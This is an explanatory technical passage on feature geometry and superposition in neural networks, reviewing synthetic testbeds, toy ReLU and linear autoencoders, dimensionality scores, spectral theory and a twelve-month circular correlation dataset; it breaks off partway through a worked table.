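# Synthetic data for studying feature geometry in transformers

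## Feature geometry and the reason for making the data

Feature geometry is the arrangement of the properties that a neural network represents internally. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and many properties of the text, such as its language or topic, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those lists. The geometry consists of the lengths of these directions and the angles between them. It determines which properties interfere with one another when the network uses them, and it affects how well researchers can read or edit what the network has learned.

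Nobody has a full list of the properties that a trained language model represents. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, therefore build datasets whose properties they know in advance, train small networks on them, and measure how the representations of those properties are arranged. The dataset, the network and the measurements together form a testbed.

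### Activations, features and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer in turn computes an update from the vector and adds it back. The resulting running sum for each token passes through the whole network and is called the residual stream. The numbers that the network computes on a particular input, in the stream or inside a layer, are its activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced an example in which early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out.

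A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Its value on a given input is f_i, which is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no property. Researchers have found it hard to define features more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any. A testbed avoids this difficulty because the researcher decides which properties count as features. Features that the researcher generated or defined are called ground-truth features.

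The linear representation hypothesis connects features to activations. It holds that the activation vector h on an input is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d,

where the vector w_i is the feature direction of feature i. Here d is the number of features, and m will stand for the number of dimensions available to represent them. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear.

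Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state the hypothesis relative to a given list of properties. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that such a claim is well defined only for a specific model, a place within it, a definition of the features and a dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates a claim about storing features, that activations are a weighted sum of directions, from a claim about reading them, that a linear readout can recover each value from the sum.

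### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap. The usual measure of overlap between two directions w_i and w_j is the inner product ⟨w_i, w_j⟩, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is zero when the directions are perpendicular, positive when they point roughly the same way, and negative when they point roughly opposite ways.

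Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. And a single decoder, meaning any function that takes the activations and returns estimates of the feature values, must recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy feature by feature:

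R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − f̂_i)²] / Var[f_i]

Here f̂_i is the decoder's estimate, E is the average over the data and Var is the variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. The definition requires R_i² to be at least 1 − ε, where the tolerance ε is chosen beforehand.

Overlap is defined on directions, not neurons, because a neuron can respond to several features whose directions don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example. If two features lie along perpendicular neuron axes and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is therefore weak evidence of superposition. The recoverability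 condition rules out cases where directions overlap so much that the features can't be separated.

Most of the testbeds that train an autoencoder use the same small network, which Elhage and colleagues introduced. It compresses the feature vector f to the m numbers Wf, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWf + b). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants. Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

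f̂_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j + b_i ).

The first term is the signal, which is feature i's value multiplied by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference that the other active features add when the network reads out feature i.

The effect of the interference depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension and each is present independently with probability p. The features have directions +1 and −1, so the stored number is f_1 − f_2. A ReLU decoder recovers the first feature from positive values and the second from negative ones, and fails only when both are present and cancel out. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 for p = 0.05. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are.

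Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if some linear decoder reaches the required accuracy, and non-linearly superposed if only a non-linear decoder does. A linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to the activations, can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network has stored well.

### Three words in two dimensions

In the two-feature case, interference is purely a nuisance because the features are assumed to occur independently. Words do not occur independently. With a vocabulary of December, Christmas and goal, a passage can be represented as a binary vector that records which of the three words it contains. "The church fills every December for the Christmas carols" becomes (1, 1, 0), and "A late goal settled the December derby" becomes (1, 0, 1). This loses word order and grammar, but anyone can check each entry against the passage.

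Suppose the words December, Christmas and goal each occur in half the passages of an invented collection. December and Christmas occur together in three-eighths of the passages, and goal occurs independently of both. The covariance of two features is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8 for December and Christmas, and zero for goal and either of the other words. Each word's variance, which is its covariance with itself, is 1/4.

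Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Mathematically these are the eigenvectors of the table of covariances, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its direction. In the example there are three:

- December and Christmas rising and falling together, with variance 3/8
- goal alone, with variance 1/4
- the difference between December and Christmas, with variance 1/8

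Now compress the three words to two dimensions with a linear autoencoder, the same network without the ReLU. As Prieto and colleagues recall from older theory, the best it can do is keep the top m principal components, here the first two. The learned directions then have this table of inner products, the Gram matrix WᵀW:

| | December | Christmas | goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
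| Christmas | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal of the Gram matrix holds the squared lengths of the feature directions and the other entries hold their overlaps, so the matrix contains the whole feature geometry. For the carols passage, the reconstruction of December is 1/2 from its own signal plus 1/2 from Christmas, which gives the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive. For the derby passage, the interference is harmful because December and Christmas are both reconstructed as 1/2, although Christmas is absent. Only a quarter of the passages contain one of the two words without the other, so the arrangement still does more good than harm overall. R² is 0.75 for December and for Christmas, and 1 for goal.

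However, December and Christmas now lie along the same direction, so no decoder can determine which one occurred alone. The example is too small to show the more interesting possibility, in which many partly related features have directions that are close but not identical.

Researchers also run PCA on the learned directions, mainly to plot them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that the full set of PCA coordinates preserves every inner product between the mean-centered vectors. A plot of only the first two coordinates doesn't preserve these inner products, so what looks like a flat circle may ripple in the omitted dimensions.

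### What a language model does not reveal

One pattern that the testbeds are meant to explain came from a very small language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons whose activations they wanted to decompose. To estimate the model's features, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on 8 billion activation vectors. They then pooled the directions from three runs, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 learned features, and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep nearby points close together.

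The directions formed many clusters, with small angles between the directions of similar features. One cluster held features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and another held features for Arabic script. This did not fit the group's earlier toy models, in which features repel one another and spread out roughly evenly. A later informal forum post, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, reported interpretable clusters among sparse-autoencoder directions for two larger models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. Other researchers have found the months of the year arranged in a circle inside language models, which an even spread does not explain either.

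Bricken and colleagues offered two explanations for the clusters. Related features may sit together because they tend to be active together, or because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, the features for digits and for letters in base64 predict nearly the same next tokens. The group suspected that the second explanation was more important.

It is hard to decide between these using the language model alone, and harder still to be sure of the pattern itself, because every angle in the plot is between estimated features. The number of base64 features went from one to three to many more as the tool was given more directions. Bricken and colleagues plausibly read this as the tool resolving a tight group of true features in finer detail, but a tool that splits one feature into several near-copies would also produce a cluster. As a partial check, they trained a second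 transformer from a different random start and matched its features to those of the first. The median correlation between the activity of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The estimates are therefore reproducible, but they could still share a bias because the same method produced both sets.

Estimated features can reconstruct activations well and still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found, using artificial activations, that sparse autoencoders can do this while missing most of the true features. The only way to score an estimated direction is to compare it with the true one, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that this is possible only on synthetic models. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave the same reason for inventing their inputs, which was that they had no ground truth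 for features.

### Four kinds of controlled data

Researchers can obtain known features in four ways, which differ mainly in how much of the data they make themselves and how much they take from natural language.

Fully generated inputs give the researcher the most control. In the basic setup of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and a weight sets how much errors on it count toward the loss. The researcher can change the sparsity of one feature, retrain, and read the new angles between features directly from the weight matrix W. Researchers have the same control when they train transformers on generated sequences. It remains unclear whether language has the properties they build into the data. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks, and Shi and colleagues stress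 that the shapes change with the training objective and the feature statistics, so a shape found in synthetic data may only reflect the assumptions used to generate it.

A researcher can instead reduce real text to features that anyone can verify, as in the three-word example. Bag-of-Words Superposition, the testbed of Prieto and colleagues, does this with a vocabulary of thousands of words. The correlations then come from human writing rather than a formula, but the researcher can no longer strengthen one correlation while holding the rest fixed. The network's task also differs greatly from a language model's, because the network only has to reproduce which words occurred. Such a testbed mostly provides evidence about the first of the two explanations for clustering. If related words cluster in an autoencoder, then occurring together is enough to produce clusters there, but similar effects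 on the next token could still be the larger cause in a transformer.

Editing the statistics of real text restores some of the lost control. Karkada and colleagues counted how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia, deleted the counts for pairs of months, and computed word vectors from the rest. The vectors for the months still formed a circle. Edits like this can test whether a particular statistic is necessary for a particular shape, which observing unedited text cannot do. However, the theory behind the experiment only covers word vectors, which are fixed for each word. A language model adjusts its representation of a word to the context, so it can represent "May" the month differently from "may" the verb.

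The remaining approach generates activations directly, without training a network to produce them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) choose 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, decide at random which features are active on each sample, and add up the active directions to make artificial activations. They then run a sparse autoencoder on these activations and compare its output with the directions they chose. Because the true features are known, unlike in a language model, the sparse autoencoder can be scored against them. The method cannot explain where a geometry comes from, because the researchers chose it. In their standard configuration, the directions start out random and an extra step pushes them further apart, so features that are often active together do not end up close to each other, whereas in the one-layer transformer they did. The linear representation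 hypothesis also holds by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a lower bound. A sparse autoencoder that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model, but success does not show how well it would handle activations that are not sums of fixed directions.

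## Independent sparse features and regular shapes

The testbed method began with Elhage and colleagues, who asked whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions when the data make that worthwhile. They built three assumptions about real features into their data: each feature is rarely active, features outnumber dimensions, and some matter more than others.

In the basic data generator the features are independent, and their nonzero values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that a feature is zero is its sparsity S, and p = 1 − S is the probability that it is active. Training the ReLU autoencoder minimizes the weighted squared error

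L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (f_i − f̂_i)²

where the outer sum runs over the inputs and I_i is the weight, or importance, of feature i.

In an introductory experiment, Elhage and colleagues compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. At a sparsity of 0.8, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. At 0.9, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions or 80 in 20, also stored more features as sparsity rose.

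### Why the ReLU matters

A linear autoencoder doesn't do this at any sparsity. Up to scale, and for independent features that average zero, its loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. With two equally important features and one dimension, storing one feature and dropping the other gives a total loss of 1. Storing both in opposite directions reduces the first sum to zero but raises the second to 2, so the linear network does better by dropping a feature.

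The ReLU changes the second sum. On an input where only feature i is active, with value 1, feature j's interference term becomes ReLU(⟨w_i, w_j⟩ + b_j)². With b_j at zero, this term is zero whenever ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ is zero or negative. A slightly negative b_j also cancels small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the signal too. As features become sparser, a larger share of inputs have at most one active feature, so negative overlaps add less to the loss.

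In the earlier case of two independent yes-or-no features in one dimension, with p = 0.05, storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p = 0.05. Outputting the dropped feature's average instead only lowers this to 0.0475. Storing the two in opposite directions reduces the error to 2p² = 0.005, because the network misreads them only when both are active. This reduction requires the ReLU. With the best linear decoder, R² is 1/2 for each feature and the total error is 0.0475, the same as dropping one feature and outputting its average.

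### Abrupt changes between arrangements

The same calculation can include importance. With the original values between 0 and 1, dropping a second feature of importance I adds Ip/3 to the expected loss. When both features are active, the error on each equals the smaller of the two values, so sharing the dimension adds (1 + I)p²/6, where the other feature has importance 1. For directions of length 1 and no bias, sharing gives the lowest loss when I is between p/(2 − p) and (2 − p)/p. Below that range, dropping the second feature is better, and above it, dropping the first is better. The range runs from about 0.026 to 39 at p = 0.05 and from 1/3 to 3 at p = 0.5, and it shrinks to the single value I = 1 at p = 1.

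Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training ten networks at each setting, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. The networks dropped the second feature, represented both features in the same dimension, or represented only the second, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing.

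In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without a bias exactly. When the two independent features are both important and often active, the best solution gives them nearly the same weight, about 1/√2, so the network can't distinguish them. Two features can therefore lie along the same direction without being related in the data.

### Three features in a plane

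With three features and two dimensions, the directions can point 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of each pair is −1/2. Shi and colleagues work through what a ReLU decoder with no bias recovers in this case. If one feature is active with value t, the three readouts before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact for any t. If all three features are active with the same value, their contributions cancel and the stored vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

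When exactly two yes-or-no features are active, the decoder outputs 1/2 for each, for a squared error of 0.5. Weighting the cases by their probabilities at p = 0.05 gives the triangle a total expected error of about 0.0039. Using one opposite pair and giving the third feature its own dimension gives an expected error of 0.005. The triangle has the lower error for any p below 1/3. It has more overlaps than the opposite pair, but they are weaker, so two active features only partly reduce each other's outputs, while an opposite pair cancels completely.

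### Measuring a feature's share of a dimension

To describe arrangements too large to draw, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j ⟨ŵ_i, w_j⟩²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator measures how much all the features together use feature i's direction. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1, and a feature that the network has dropped scores 0.

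For directions of length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is a sum of squared cosines. In an opposite pair, the feature contributes 1 and its partner contributes (−1)² = 1, so D_i = 1/2. In a triangle, the other two features contribute 1/4 each, so D_i = 1/1.5 = 2/3. In a pentagon, two of the other features lie at 72 degrees, with cosine 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with cosine −0.809, so the sum is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5 and D_i = 2/5.

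| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared cosines | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8/3 | 3/8 |

In each row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many sparsity levels. The features' scores clustered at the fractions in the table, rather than falling smoothly as they would if features gradually packed more tightly with rising sparsity. Over a wide range of sparsity, nearly every feature the networks represented was in an opposite pair.

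These shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which asks how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. If the number of stored features and their lengths are fixed, minimizing interference on inputs with one active feature is a similar packing problem. For five charges, the solution is a double pyramid with a triangular base. In the networks, three of the five features scored 2/3 and two scored 1/2, because the double pyramid consists of a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair along the perpendicular axis. No cluster appeared at 3/5, the score each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Features in the triangle don't interfere with features in the pair. The networks had divided the 30-dimensional space into many small, mutually perpendicular subspaces.

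The pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who thought it was probably due at least in part to their toy model. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar dimensionality plots, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. A later section discusses whether such shapes occur in language models.

The score also squares the inner products, so two features with identical directions score 1/2 each, just like an opposite pair. December and Christmas in the earlier three-word example each score 1/2, although no decoder can separate them. The signs in the Gram matrix distinguish the two cases.

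### Unequal and correlated features

Regular shapes depend on the features being interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues took five features in a plane, each active with probability 0.05, and varied how often one was active. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often, stretching the pentagon, and moved closer when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement dropped the rare feature and placed the other four in two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

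They also relaxed the assumption of independence, in two ways. In a correlated set, a single draw decides whether all the features are zero or all are active, although their values when active remain independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time. They first used two dimensions so that they could plot the results:

- With two correlated pairs, the members of each pair got perpendicular directions. The overlaps fell between features from different pairs, which are seldom active together.
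- With two anticorrelated pairs, the members of each pair got opposite directions. The ReLU then makes no errors within a pair, because its members are never active together.
- With three correlated pairs there was no room for every pair to be perpendicular. The six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features do not form such a hexagon.

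In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between features in different sets.

These experiments are relevant to the clusters found in the one-layer language model. Independent features spread apart in this testbed, but correlated features ended up next to each other when space was short. A positive overlap between two features that are active together does less damage than a negative one, which would cancel the signal. The work on constructive interference in the next section starts from this observation. When the network had room, however, it placed features that occur together at right angles instead of clustering them.

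A third outcome was merging. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three correlated pairs in two dimensions and varied how often the pairs were active:

| Probability of being active | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | all six features separate, in a hexagon |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above 0.5 | closest to PCA |

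A merged pair shares one direction, the pair's first principal component, which stores the sum of the two features and discards the difference. Merging loses little because the two features are always active together and differ only in their values. The principal component carries about 87% of the pair's variance at p = 0.05 and about 80% at p = 0.5. Merging therefore loses slightly more as features become more common, yet training produces merged pairs more often. The reason must be that interference among separately stored features grows faster than this loss. Elhage and colleagues describe a tradeoff between PCA and superposition, with correlation favoring PCA and sparsity favoring superposition.

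### A different loss gives different shapes

The regular shapes come from a network that must reproduce every feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) keeps the features independent but changes the task. Here the network must output a single number, y = Σ_i v_i f_i², where f_i is the value of feature i and v_i is its importance. It computes m weighted sums of the features, squares each one, and adds the squares and a constant. When there are more features than dimensions, it can't get every term right.

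If the features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the constant takes its best value, the expected squared error works out to

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

As in the linear autoencoder, one sum penalizes missing features and the other penalizes interference. Here k is the kurtosis, the average of f_i⁴, which is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from it. A larger k increases the penalty for missing features relative to the penalty for interference, which favors superposition. A normal distribution has k = 3. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, has k = 9/(5p), which is 36 at p = 0.05.

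Scherlis and colleagues asked how the network should divide its m dimensions. They measured each feature's share by its capacity, which Shi and colleagues show is the same quantity as D_i. Giving a feature more capacity reduces the loss, but for sparse features each further bit helps less. The best division equalizes the marginal benefit across all features that share dimensions. With λ as the cut-off that makes the shares add up to m, the solution for k above 3 is:

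- a feature with v_i of at least λ gets a full dimension
- a feature with v_i of 2λ/(k − 1) or less gets nothing
- a feature in between gets a fraction.

At k = 36 the lower limit is about 0.057λ, so features can share dimensions even when their importance differs by a factor of more than 17. When k is 3 or less (here, p of 0.6 or more), sharing brings no advantage, and the m most important features each get their own dimension.

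This agrees with the phase changes in the ReLU autoencoder, since very important features again get their own dimension and unimportant ones get none. The geometry differs in that all the features that share dimensions form one large group, in which each overlaps with many others, instead of the autoencoder's many small groups that don't interact.

Scherlis and colleagues base their explanation on the lengths of the directions. Within one group that uses its dimensions fully, a feature's squared length must be proportional to its share. Minimizing their loss produces that proportion anyway, so one large group doesn't raise the loss, and it allows the shares to take any values. They suggest that the autoencoder's loss requires lengths that don't follow this proportion. Small groups allow such lengths because the network can scale each group separately. But the shares within each group must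 add up to a whole number of dimensions, which is why scores such as 1/2 and 2/3 recur.

The two networks differ in both task and activation function, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squaring in their network with either ReLU or GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, the map of outcomes kept its general shape. This makes the task the more likely cause, but the evidence is indirect because the map records one feature's share, not the full arrangement.

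Superposition can also reduce loss without regular shapes. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as t³, and proved bounds on how far the loss can fall. With a cubic activation, superposition allows a reduction of order pm³, compared with at most order pm without superposition, provided that features are extremely rare (p below roughly 1/m³) and there are more than m³ of them. Their proof achieves this order by constructing a set of directions that only need to be close to perpendicular to one another. The result applies to symmetric features of equal importance and a network without a bias, and it doesn't establish which arrangement training finds.

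### What the spectral theory proves

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of why the features split into separate groups. It studies the matrix F = WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per dimension and stays the same however the features are ordered. The Gram matrix WᵀW has one row and one column per feature, so its blocks are hard to see unless the features are already sorted into groups.

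In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair along the perpendicular line, which gives the double pyramid again. F multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the line by 2, so the plane and the line are its eigenspaces, with eigenvalues 3/2 and 2. When the feature directions have length 1, each feature's dimensionality is the reciprocal of its eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for heads and tails.

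The theory assumes that the dimensionalities of all features add up to m, meaning that all capacity is used. From this, Ivanov and colleagues prove that each direction w_i lies entirely within one eigenspace of F, and that D_i = ‖w_i‖²/λ, where λ is now the eigenvalue of that space. The proof compares D_i with the leverage score, a standard measure of how much a matrix depends on one of its columns. D_i cannot exceed the leverage score, and the leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. If the D_i add up to m, each must equal its leverage score, which is possible only when w_i lies in a single eigenspace.

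The features therefore fall into groups that don't interfere with one another. Within each group the directions form a tight frame, so together they cover every direction of their subspace equally. Triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra are tight frames. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that any matrix using its full capacity splits into such groups. Ivanov and colleagues add ways to measure how far an individual feature departs from this ideal and to classify shapes by their symmetries.

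The evidence for this assumption is experimental. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 ReLU autoencoders with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout, though at high sparsity they fell slightly short and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. They checked the assumption only in toy models, and it remains a hypothesis that these arrangements are stable during training.

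Even where it holds, the theorem usually doesn't determine the shape. Two perpendicular directions in a plane, together with a copy of both rotated by 45 degrees, form a tight frame in which every feature scores 1/2. Two perpendicular opposite pairs give the same scores, but the ReLU autoencoder would do badly with the rotated version because some of its overlaps are strongly positive. The theory explains the form of the scores, but the choice of pairs over other arrangements still depends on the loss and the data. The exception is a group of equal-length features with just one more feature than dimensions, which must form a regular simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

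### When a low score does not mean a dropped feature

The dimensionality score can also wrongly suggest superposition when a network has trained too briefly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiments with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. In the easiest case, with 20 features, each feature can have its own dimension. Yet at a sparsity of 0.99, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. Rare features contribute to few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle.

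The hardest case was 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99. The network represented all of them, even though each scored about 0.08 and the audit treated scores below 0.1 as a sign that the network had dropped a feature. The average squared length of their directions was about 1.40, compared with 1 for a feature that has its own dimension, and the reconstruction loss was low. Each feature overlapped slightly with very many others, which Bal calls diffuse sharing.

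Part of the confusion comes from the formula, which the audit prints with w_i in the denominator where Elhage and colleagues use ŵ_i, its rescaled copy. The audit also gives an example in which a feature with almost no length scores a perfect 1. This is true only of the printed version, so the code probably used it too. The original formula multiplies the printed version's result by the squared length, giving about 1.40 × 0.08 = 0.11, just above the cut-off.

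A fixed cut-off would still be a poor test of whether the network has dropped a feature. The scores can't add up to more than m, so their average can't exceed m/d, here 20/160 = 0.125. A score of 0.11 is therefore close to the highest that 160 equal features could all have. With more than 200 features in 20 dimensions, the average would be below 0.1 however well the network represented them. The length of w_i is a better guide.

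Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, describe the same kind of arrangement at a much larger scale. They trained the ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active on each input, and varied the number of dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the number of dimensions grew, the network represented more features, until it represented all of them with directions of nearly equal length.

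The width at which this happens grows roughly as E·log(d/E), where E is the average number of active features. This is because dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, whereas the interference from keeping it shrinks as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues predict the losses and the number of represented features quite accurately by treating the overlaps as random noise, without reference to any particular shape.

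In Bal's hardest case, with 1.6 active features on average, the expression comes to about 7, well below the 20 dimensions available. The theory therefore predicts full representation, although it strictly applies only when many features are active at once. Guo and colleagues associate pairs and polygons with the opposite extreme, where only a few features are active and only a few dimensions are available.

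## Twelve binary features with circular correlations

In the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, features were either always active together or unrelated. Words are related by degrees; January, for example, occurs more often with February and December than with August. Prieto and colleagues built a small dataset with graded correlations like these. Each sample has twelve bits, one for each month, and the bits for nearby months tend to be active together.

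### Generating the data

Month k, counted from 0 to 11, has a fixed position on a circle at the angle 30°·k. The program generates one sample in four steps:

1. Pick one of the twelve months at random, take its angle, and add a little Gaussian noise. Call the result θ.
2. Convert θ to a point on the unit circle, (cos θ, sin θ).
3. For each month k, take the inner product of this point with the month's own point, which equals cos(θ − 30°k). Multiply it by a constant β and add a constant b. The result, ℓ_k = β cos(θ − 30°k) + b, is the log-odds that the month is active.
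4. Convert each ℓ_k to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ_k)), and flip an independent coin with that probability to set bit k to 1 or 0.

The months share nothing except the angle. A larger β makes the probabilities fall off more sharply around the circle, and a lower b makes all months rarer. The default values are β = 5, b = −2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. When the noise happens to be zero, the probabilities are:

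| Distance from the chosen month | Log-odds | Probability of being active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 1 month | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 months | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 4 months | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 months | −6.3 | 0.002 |
| 6 months | −7.0 | 0.001 |

An average sample therefore has about 4.3 active months, and each month is active in about 36% of samples. The data are quite dense at these settings, although Prieto and colleagues describe them as keeping the extreme sparsity of real word data. They also write that a large β with no angular noise nearly always gives a single active month per sample. That is true only if b falls as β rises. With b fixed at −2, a very large β switches on the chosen month and the two months on either side of it.

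### A circle, then opposite pairs

Prieto and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder and a ReLU autoencoder on these data at different bottleneck widths m and compared their Gram matrices. The linear autoencoder's directions captured the top m principal components, as PCA theory predicts. With m = 2, the twelve months lay on a circle in calendar order.

Below m = 6, the ReLU network recovered the same circular structure. From m = 6 to m = 10, it arranged the months in opposite pairs instead, as such networks often do with sparse independent features. At m = 12, each month had its own nearly perpendicular direction, and the weights no longer reflected the order of the months.

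The first change is less abrupt than it appears from these numbers. Prieto and colleagues compared the two networks' Gram matrices at every width from 2 to 12. They describe the matrices as similar at two and three dimensions and diverging after that. By eight dimensions, the ReLU network's matrix had only a few substantial overlaps.

The same sequence appeared with two other correlation structures, so the early agreement between linear and ReLU networks doesn't depend on the circle. Both structures come from changing steps 2 and 3. In the first, the point moves along a figure of eight, (sin θ, sin 2θ), and each feature has a fixed point on the same curve. In the second, the point is uniformly distributed on a sphere, and the features' points are spread almost evenly over it.

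The figure-of-eight curve crosses itself at the origin, so two of the twelve features have the fixed point (0, 0). Their log-odds equal b whatever the angle is, so they are independent of all the other features.

### How interference can help

In the linear network, WᵀW converges to a matrix P that projects the data onto the top m principal components. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that a linear autoencoder with learned constants, such as this one, is equivalent to one without them that is trained on data with the average subtracted. In the following derivation, f_i therefore means the feature's value minus its average.

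The signal for feature i is now P_ii f_i, and the interference is the sum of P_ij f_j over the other features. Together they make up the reconstruction f̂_i, so with ε_i = f_i − f̂_i as the reconstruction error,

interference on i = (1 − P_ii) f_i − ε_i.

If the data vary in at most m directions (their covariance matrix has rank at most m), the projection loses nothing, so ε_i is zero and the interference equals (1 − P_ii) f_i. Since P_ii lies between 0 and 1, the interference always has the same sign as the feature and supplies the part that the signal lacks. The P_ii add up to m, so they average m/d, and most of the reconstruction comes from interference when the bottleneck is narrow, with m much smaller than d.

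For twelve months and two dimensions, the projection onto the circle is

P_ij = cos(30°(i − j))/6.

Each month's own share P_ii is 1/6. Take a smooth pattern in which month k has the value cos(30°k − θ), with positive values on one side of the year and negative values on the other. Multiplying this pattern by P returns it unchanged. If θ points exactly at January, the contributions to January's reconstruction are:

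| Source | Value of the month | Overlap with January | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
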